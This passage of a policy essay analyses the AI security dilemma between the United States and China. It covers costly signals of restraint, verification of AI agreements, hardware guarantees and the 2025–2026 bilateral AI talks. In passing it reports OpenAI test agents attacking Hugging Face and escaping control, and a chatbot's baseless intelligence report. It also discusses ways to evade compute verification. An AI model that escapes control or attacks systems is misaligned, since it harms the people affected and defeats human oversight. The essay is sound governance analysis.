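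Autonomous weapons may be a practical case. Stafford and colleagues say that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robots because the robots might kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A partial safety improvement could persuade governments to field the robots while serious risks remain. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it substantially reduces the danger. Researchers could also try to make a less powerful weapon safer, so that states choose it instead.

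In the model, both states have the same safety technology, so it doesn't directly cover an advance that one side keeps to itself. Such an advance could be even more alarming, because the leader could move sooner while the laggard's systems remained as dangerous as before.

### What later studies add

The model dates from November 2022. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes it as combining the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of patent races. Later work has examined more closely what the racers know about each other and what they do when they fall behind.

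Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. On balance, public information about capabilities makes the race less risky than private information, except when even a small lead makes victory much more likely. A developer that publishes dangerous-capability test results to be responsible also reveals how far ahead it is, so the effect on a rival depends partly on how close the race turns out to be.

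Stafford and colleagues had also predicted that a laggard may take more risks than a state level with its rival when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning by cutting corners. A laggard with little chance tends to give up, and one that catches up may become more careful because it can get the same performance more safely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behavior in people. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their choices also depended on the opponent's earlier actions, so appetite for risk alone did not explain them. These findings support the model's prediction about capable laggards more than its prediction about safer technology, because they concern a player's position and the opponent's conduct.

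The effect of the opponent's conduct is mildly encouraging, because if people respond to unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own, caution by one side may make it easier for the other to be cautious. But the rival has to see that caution, and a participant in an experiment usually gets clearer information about the other player's last move than a government gets about a foreign AI company.

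### Why a rival might still be reassured

Knowing that a government fears losing control of AI can reassure even a rival that distrusts its intentions. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that sees a greater risk of losing control needs less assurance about its rival before it holds back. Chinese officials who learn that the Americans take this risk seriously therefore have more reason to expect them to hold back. This can be true even if the officials think the Americans are greedy, because a greedy government gains nothing from a system it cannot control.

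A rival should draw different conclusions from evidence that a government is worried about AI safety and evidence that its safety research has succeeded. A large research effort on an unsolved problem suggests that the government sees a serious danger in building an AI system. A breakthrough that reduces the chance of an accident from 40 to 10 per cent removes much of that reason to wait. The rival may then face a government that is less likely to cause an accident but more likely to build the system.

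Whether the rival ends up safer depends on which of these two effects is larger. Suppose China thinks a finished American system would bring a 10 per cent chance of deliberate attack and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of a loss of control that harms everyone. The chance of at least one is 28 per cent. Safety work that halves the risk of losing control lowers this to 19 per cent. But if the same work raises the chance that the Americans build the system from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall danger to China rises slightly, from 14 to about 15 per cent. If the Americans were going to build it anyway, China is clearly better off with the safety work.

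The case for seeing AI safety work as reassuring is strongest when a race is already under way. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with others, because a loss of control could endanger all of humanity. A Chinese official who doubts every American promise could still accept this reasoning. He would welcome the safety work because it reduces the chance of an accident, but still plan for the possibility that the Americans would use a controllable system against China.

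### Sharing safety with a rival

A state can go further and help make its rival's systems safer. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, report that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, in the early 1960s. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The United States withheld sensitive information about the weapons themselves, which it could do because the early locks were simple enough to explain without it.

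Sharing the locks was sensible but weak evidence of defensive intent. Even a greedy United States would have wanted to prevent an unauthorized Soviet launch, since the missiles might have hit American cities. The case shows that rivals can cooperate on safety without first deciding what each other's aims are. Sharing a lock would probably be harder if the other side needed detailed knowledge of the weapon to understand it.

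AI safety techniques often resemble that more complicated lock, because many depend on how developers train and operate their models. For each area of possible cooperation, Bucknall and colleagues ask whether it could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

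The researchers judge verification research to be one of the less risky areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power went into training. Confirming a claim does not usually make a system more capable. But inspectors at a data center might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools that later let it cheat. They suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knows in advance how much the other can see.

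The other promising area is shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident and general standards for protecting model weights. These mostly record what all sides already know, so nobody has to reveal much. However, governments and companies sometimes use standards to promote their own interests.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations more difficult. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments, but a partner could also use it to build something dangerous. Joint testing may reveal how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, or require one side to give the other access to its models. The risk depends on what is tested. Testing whether a model produces false or biased statements is much less sensitive than testing whether it can attack a power grid. The researchers do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas altogether.

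Their analysis covers the risks of cooperating, not how much cooperation reveals about intent. Safer forms of cooperation probably reveal less. A greedy state could safely agree on the definition of an incident, so a rival would learn little from its agreement. It would be more reluctant to let foreign researchers test its most advanced model, but a security seeker might be reluctant too. As in Kydd's model of reassurance, the difficulty is finding a step that a security seeker would take and a greedy state would not.

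Low-risk cooperation may still be useful because it can lead to steps that reveal more. In the Joint Verification Experiment during the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues say this helped progress on arms control agreements. American and Chinese AI researchers already have some of the necessary contacts. Since 2017, China has supplied more co-authors for American AI safety papers than any other foreign country, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

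The leader could also make its help conditional. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nobody can enforce the pact, so it has to be worth keeping for both sides. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them. The rival can judge such an offer by its own interests, so the leader doesn't have to prove that its safety work is a sign of goodwill.

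## What could make a promise of restraint in AI believable?

A state that expects to lead in AI could promise never to use its lead to threaten another state's survival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable, mainly for its own safety. A rival that thought the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage might attack first, and even a war that the United States won could be ruinous. Under such a promise, the United States would keep building powerful AI, and would have to persuade its rivals that it would leave them alone even when it no longer needed to.

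Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to hurt a state today may be trivial once it has gained overwhelming power. Suppose a country that produces $30 trillion a year leaves a $3 trillion deposit that it loses if it breaks its promise. If AI makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit shrinks from a tenth of a year's output to a hundredth. Other states could add little to the penalty, because a country that dominates them no longer depends on their goodwill.

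The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a state's aims may change. New leaders may take office, as in any rivalry, but the same leaders may also come to want more once they could have it without risk. Nobody has held that much power before, so leaders' past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use it.

### What each kind of cost can do

Patell and Guest test Quek's four kinds of cost in a simple game. The United States is either a security seeker or greedy, and its rival does not know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

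Suppose each side would lose 4 in a war now. If the rival waits and the United States uses its advantage, the rival loses 20, a greedy United States gains 10, and a security-seeking United States gains nothing. If the United States holds back, both get 0. The rival therefore does better to attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance (4/20) that the United States would use its advantage. Suppose it sees a 40 per cent chance. It would then lose 8 on average by waiting, so without a signal it attacks and both sides lose 4. The table shows what each kind of American government gets if its signal persuades the rival to wait.

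| Signal | Security seeker | Greedy government |
|---|---|---|
| A sunk or installment cost of 3 | −3 | 7, by using its advantage |
| A sunk or installment cost of 5 | −5 | 5, by using its advantage |
| A penalty or deposit of 6 | 0 | 4, by using its advantage |
| A penalty or deposit of 12 | 0 | 0, by holding back |

Sunk and installment costs fail for the same reason as burning money. A security seeker would give up as much as 4 to avoid the war, but a greedy government would give up as much as 14 because it also expects to gain 10.

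Tying hands and reducible costs (the penalties and deposits in the table) depend on whether the government keeps its word. A penalty of 6 is too small, because a greedy government could make the promise, break it and still gain 4. With a penalty of 12, it would lose 2 by using its advantage, so it holds back. In general, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from attack. Both kinds of government then make the promise, and the rival is safe without knowing which one it faces.

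In Patell and Guest's model, a deposit is riskier than a later penalty because a state that leaves one loses it if the rival is not persuaded and war comes anyway. With a deposit of 12, the United States would end up with −16 instead of −4, so it should leave the deposit only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that this will prevent the war. A later penalty avoids this risk, but somebody has to be able to impose it on a state that dominates everyone else.

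A promise can also reveal motives in one special case. Suppose a greedy government fears that its rival will catch up if it leaves its advantage unused, and counts this as a loss of 5. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 15, the government would lose 5 whether it kept its promise or broke it. It would lose only 4 by refusing to promise and fighting now, so it would rather do that. The rival could then trust any government that did promise. But this works only because the greedy government prefers an immediate war to restraint.

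A promise of restraint is also harder to believe because a government's aims can change. Even if the rival fully trusts the present government, it should wait only if it sees at most a 20 per cent chance that a later one will use the advantage. If the rival would lose 100 from defeat instead of 20, that limit falls to 4 per cent. Patell and Guest say that a change of aims can undo a promise even when it is backed by a large penalty. This seems only partly right, since a penalty that would stop a greedy government today would also stop one that turned greedy later. The promise could still fail if later leaders want dominance more than the penalty allowed for, or if the penalty has lost its value by then.

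Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were more hopeful about costly signals in AI in their earlier paper *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They applied the same four kinds of cost, counting public commitments to test models as tying hands, testing facilities as sunk costs, tools that account for the use of chips as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. They were mainly concerned with misperception and accidental escalation, where modest signals can help. Investing in interpretable models would not pass Patell and Guest's stricter test, because a greedy government would recover its investment too.

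### How much reassurance does a rival need?

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) claims that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. The paper instead proposes keeping any state from getting that far ahead. States would threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects, with mild interference first and harsher steps later, and would eventually back agreed limits with verification.

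Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. Their better argument is that a real rival would have several doubts, and so would need less reassurance. Suppose Russia sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against Russia. Together these make the danger to Russia 24 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which it would attack in the example. The United States would only have to lower the last figure from 80 to 65 per cent to bring the danger below that threshold. If Russia were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the United States would have to lower that figure to 20 per cent. Russia might also expect to catch up eventually, and then the promise would only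 have to last until it did.

The Russian example shows that cheap talk would fail, as Patell and Guest accept, but not that penalties or inspections would fail too. Still, the doubts that make reassurance easier may disappear as AI improves, so a promise that satisfies Russia now might not later.

A signal of restraint can also reduce a rival's doubts that the other side will gain an advantage. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for weapons designed with AI could suggest that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. If the rules led Russia to put the chance of the United States gaining an advantage at 80 per cent instead of 60, and the chance of its using that advantage at 70 per cent instead of 80, the overall danger would rise from 24 to 28 per cent.

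Under Hendrycks and Khoja's alternative, states could also misread each other's intentions. They think rivals will have "ample confirmation" that a state is belligerent if it protects its AI project against sabotage and refuses transparency and talks. Kydd's reasoning about build-ups implies that this is much weaker evidence than they suggest, because a frightened state would also protect its data centers, especially after others had started to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid protective measures that could look like a drastic escalation, but a state that follows this advice has to leave itself open to attack.

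### Limits built into models and chips

Patell and Guest's mildest technical proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models. This would be a weak signal because the United States already pledged the same in the UN Charter, but a public procedure for changing the specification would make it harder to drop the principle quietly.

A more ambitious version is a model that refuses to help attack another country, even if its own government orders it to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning a step that makes an attack very difficult or impossible rather than just expensive. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse that reliably, and a rival would still have to confirm that the government had not retrained the model or hidden others. Even a model that refused to design weapons might do scientific research that a military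 could turn into weapons without its help.

The model might also help build a successor that lacked the limit. Patell and Guest consider making each model pass its limits on to the next, but this would conflict with AI safety work. Developers want to be able to correct a model's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong, and a limit that nobody can remove would reduce that ability.

Limits built into the hardware might be harder to undo. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A secure processor would monitor the information entering and leaving an AI chip and block any computation that broke an agreed rule, such as a training run above a certain size. If someone tampered with the device, the chip would stop working. The parties to an agreement could update the rules together.

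A rival would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the secure processor together, or that each bloc could supply its own and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

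Inspectors would also have to oversee the factories and test samples of the finished devices. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. That might be enough to prevent large-scale cheating, but Aarne and Petrie note that someone might need only one compromised device to get a powerful model out of the system. Rivals would also have to keep track of older chips without the device and make sure nobody was secretly making new chips.

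FlexHEGs are not ready. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters that count a chip's computations, for example, still had no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Such a scheme is practicable because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, and by then that might no longer be true.

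### Laws, deposits and weapons that cannot strike first

Giving Congress more control over the use of force would not require new technology. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without its prior approval, and Patell and Guest suggest at least requiring consultation before any attack on a foreign state. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

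Such a law is attractive mainly because more people would have to change their aims before the United States attacked. If the president and Congress each had a 30 per cent chance of turning greedy, independently, requiring both to agree would reduce the danger from 30 to 9 per cent. In practice, the reduction could be smaller, because the same crisis or election might change both. A foreign government can read the law, but it cannot see whether a secret program complies with it.

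Deposits held by a third party could impose a much larger cost, but deciding when to return them is hard. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing many American AI chips in another country. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the promise lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it.

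A rival would have to know that the chips were really there, that the United States did not have enough other chips at home, and that the host would dare to act. The first is the easiest to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as an established but invasive method. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But knowing where the chips are does not help if the United States has already used them to design the weapons it needs, because losing them would then do it little harm.

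Patell and Guest's most speculative proposals concern the weapons themselves. An "active shield", an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler, could fire only after an enemy had attacked. If such weapons worked, a rival could learn as much from them as from a fort. But a rival can see that a fort cannot advance, whereas the limit on an active shield would be in its software.

Rivals would have to inspect that software, make sure nobody could alter it, and check that the United States had few other weapons capable of a first strike. They would also have to be sure that the United States could not fake an attack on itself to unlock the shields. The United States, in turn, would worry that an enemy might hide a real attack to keep the shields locked. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location.

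### Finding what a state has not declared

Patell and Guest hope that several of these measures together could reassure a rival even if none could alone. But a single secret AI system could defeat most of them. It could ignore the public specification, run on chips without the special processor and design weapons that can strike first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks: checking that a state uses its declared computing power as it claims, and checking that it has no undeclared computing power.

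Even the first task is harder than its nuclear equivalent. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the INF treaty. Inspectors under that treaty told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do.

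Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances considerably. States could start using the other methods fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

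Research in 2026 made some progress on the technical methods but did not close the gap. According to Ansari, software can recognize AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a user who disguises the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) investigates how to monitor a whole data center through its connection to the outside world, without a processor that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Such inspections require a government to let its rival into its most sensitive buildings.

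The second task, finding undeclared computing power, may be the harder one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this will be the first part of verification to fail, as developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but they may miss smaller ones. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. If only 100,000 of those 3.4 million were held secretly, they could fill more than ten data centers too small for satellites to find reliably. Intelligence agencies can probably trace more chips than Epoch AI, which relied on public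 sources, but a rival would need to be confident that its agencies had missed very little.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also calls secret data centers the most difficult problem, and predicts that it will get worse once AI systems can do AI research. A secret project now needs many human experts, any of whom might reveal it. Whistleblowers and interviews would be much less useful if a project needed only chips, and they are among the few verification methods that states could use soon.

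All these methods are better suited to checking what a state builds than how the state will use it. A state could obey every rule about training and still use a permitted system to attack. The limits on development that Hendrycks and Khoja want are therefore easier to verify than a promise not to use a decisive advantage. They are also harder for the leading state to accept, because it would have to give up the advantage.

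## How have the United States and China read each other's moves on AI safety?

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI and lets each check on the other. But in 2025 and 2026 both governments proposed rules for AI safety and agreed to hold talks, while officials and scholars on each side commented publicly on the other's actions. When Jervis asked whether the Cold War was a security dilemma, he could search the archives for what leaders had said in private. Researchers asking about AI have only speeches, official summaries of meetings, and essays that often aim to influence the other side. These sources are better evidence of what each government wants its rival to think than of what it believes.

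In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI competition has many features of the security dilemma Herz described. No binding treaty governs the technology, each country doubts the other's aims, and their efforts to protect themselves have made nobody safer. Xiao is a scholar, not a government spokesperson, and her English essays are partly an appeal to American readers. But she also criticizes the Chinese government, which makes her more credible. In September 2026, she wrote that Beijing had still not publicly set out a clear agenda for the coming talks.

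### Safety talks as containment

American export controls help explain why many in China distrust American proposals on AI safety. Xiao lists the controls alongside tighter screening of foreign investment and the blacklisting of Chinese firms. Washington justified all these measures on national security grounds, while its AI Action Plan referred to "winning the AI race". From China's perspective, she writes, the measures are efforts to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony.

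A request for safety limits can arouse the same suspicion. Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that before the September 2026 talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear that Washington will use "AI safety" as it has used "national security". In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Minh Phương (2026) reports in *Trung Quốc* that Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a similar objection to American visitors on November 13.

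A CCTV post from around the start of September set two conditions for talks. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The second was for the United States to prove that its rules also bind its own companies, by investigating them and submitting them to outside audits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the post in translation.

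The second condition amounts to a demand for a costly signal. An American government that only wanted to hold China back could easily ask China to accept limits, but it would be less willing to impose strict limits on its own companies first.

According to the think tank, Washington had already done some of this. It used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, faced no such limits in the United States. But the administration had not published its rules, so Beijing could see the delays without knowing what the companies had to do. Because Washington used export controls on Anthropic, a suspicious official in Beijing could see the delay as another way to keep technology from foreigners.

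Complaining of containment may also help Beijing press for looser chip controls, so it has reason to complain whether or not it believes the charge. The conditions in the CCTV post therefore don't show how much China's leaders fear safety talks.

Another reason for the difficulty, Xiao argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), is that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while in China's diplomatic culture trust is more often a precondition for cooperation. If so, an American offer of inspections may fail because it comes too early. But China's conduct in 2026 doesn't fit a strict version of this view. According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on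 the American models' answers. Chinese officials met the Americans for talks 12 days later anyway, with the chip controls still in place.

### How Americans read Chinese proposals

The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing may take the dangers of AI seriously for selfish reasons. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects the party worries less about Chinese developers, which it believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is an American guess about Chinese thinking, but it is easier for distrustful officials in Washington to accept because it doesn't assume goodwill from Beijing.

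Some evidence points to growing Chinese concern about AI safety. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. However, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results with a release in the past year. The papers reflect researchers' interests, which may differ from what the government wants, and the missing test results suggest that the government has not pressed companies very hard.

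Some see China's moves on AI safety as a bid for influence. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that some in American policy circles took it as a response to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's international initiative on AI supply chains. Xi Jinping's speech at the launch supports this reading because it also promoted openness. Most observers took that to mean the open-weight models at the center of China's global AI strategy.

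Xiao, describing the same contest from the other side, says that some countries are writing rules within their own alliances and leaving out China and many others. A government that wanted only to protect itself might respond to that exclusion by setting up a rival organization. A government can also want influence while sincerely fearing a loss of control over AI, so the new organization is weak evidence against Xi's sincerity.

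An American belief that China promotes safety to slow the United States is harder to document. The closest statement came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the talks. "We can't pause," he said on September 8, "because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was assuming that China would use an American pause to catch up, not accusing it of proposing one for that purpose. Among analysts, Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilize the Chinese government, but they also warn against "naively trusting Chinese overtures on safety".

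The CCTV post gives this suspicion some support, since audits of American companies would burden the country in the lead. But China would ask for the same audits if it were simply afraid of American models.

Taken literally, Bessent was reasoning like a stag hunt player who would hold back if he expected the other player to do the same. But he may have been giving a convenient reason for a decision the administration had made on other grounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. One way to find out would be to ask China directly whether it would slow down too, which the Center for American Progress recommended.

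### Precautions and accidents

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary measures as hostile. Her September essay gives examples from cybersecurity. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of power inverters that connect to the internet, and officials considered security reviews of Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

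Each of these measures could be a reasonable precaution, but most also hurt a foreign competitor, so a rival can easily doubt the motive. Xiao fears a cycle of escalation, but her examples show only that both countries took such measures, not that either was responding to the other.

A precaution that also protects the rival would be harder to misread. Brundage and Werner suggest that the American government pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese companies use much of the same software, and each repair would also remove a flaw that American hackers might have used against them. A state planning cyberattacks would therefore be less willing to pay for this work than one that only wanted safer networks.

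An AI system's error almost caused a clash in the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report retold in the Huxiu commentary. During the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

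If the Americans had boarded the ship, Beijing might not have believed that a chatbot's mistake was to blame. The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the AI dialogue, since the talks began two days after CNN's report. But Xiao says Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start a dialogue, so the report can't have prompted the agreement. The incident itself still could have, because officials may have known about it much earlier.

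In the best-known incident of the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. Xiao noted that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped contain the attack, and concluded that countries need to cooperate when AI systems fail in unexpected ways. She did not treat the attack as evidence of hostile American intent. CCTV was harsher in its September post, where it denounced Anthropic and asked whether the United States should not investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models.

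There is much less evidence of how Beijing read the pauses that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training new models for a time and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Xiao's essay discusses the Hugging Face attack but not the pauses, and the passage quoted from the CCTV post does not credit the companies for them. Chinese officials would have had good reason to discount the pauses, because the companies stopped only after their own systems had escaped control, and Bessent then publicly ruled out a national pause.

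A frank account of what went wrong might reassure Beijing more than a short pause would. Helen Toner, who runs the research center CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, said that "a huge way to influence China" was to show honestly what Americans were observing and doing about it. The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The briefing would expose American weaknesses to a rival, and that risk could make it a more credible signal.

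### One dialogue with two names

The two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. They resumed them in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Thorbecke had argued that safety talks should stay separate from economic competition, because otherwise each side might use shared dangers as leverage. Including AI in the trade negotiations made that separation harder, although the American trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda.

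After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own summary. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise the texts hardly differ. Both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

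The American name came from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to this wording, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence".

The name "SI" could cause confusion. Bessent has said that the United States is ahead in "the SI race" and must stay ahead. A Chinese official might take this as a boast about American software companies, or as an admission that Washington is trying to build the kind of system that Katzke and Futerman thought could give China reason to attack.

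After the summit, Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on what the November dialogue would discuss, it reported that people working on AI in both countries saw better prospects for cooperation than a few months before. It named three topics. It said the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. The third topic was AI governance, where it said China should have a full part in discussions and more countries should have a voice.

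The second topic is the most informative. The best-known escapes so far involved American systems, so strict reporting rules would constrain the United States at least as much as China. The more hopeful tone is harder to interpret, because American chip controls were still in place and an account linked to the state broadcaster probably follows the official line. Beijing may have become less suspicious, or it may only have wanted the summit to look successful.

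The incident channel still lacked basic rules. According to the Huxiu commentary, the two sides had not settled who decides when a national security threat is serious enough to report, and China did not want Washington to make that decision alone. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Without prior agreement on these points, either government could find a warning suspicious, or take silence after an accident as an attempt to hide an attack.

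### Shenzhen and after

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies can rent. In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

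The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should go ahead without them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

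The Chinese account was more cautious. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. According to VOA, no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding Bessent described.

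TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Each side can learn little about the other's aims from such a loose understanding, since even a greedy state wants to control its own forces.

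In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese models were "dangerous" because attackers were using them, and that America's best defense was for its own companies to stay in the lead. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement with Xi. But Xiao says many in China see the lead that Washington considers defensive as an attempt to hold their country back. At a press conference, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

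UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported from Taiwan that the two governments had set their next AI session for November 27. It is unclear whether the officials met that day, and no result seems to have become public by early December. The Shenzhen meeting took place within the promised month and dealt partly with AI, but its only reported result on AI was the unwritten understanding.

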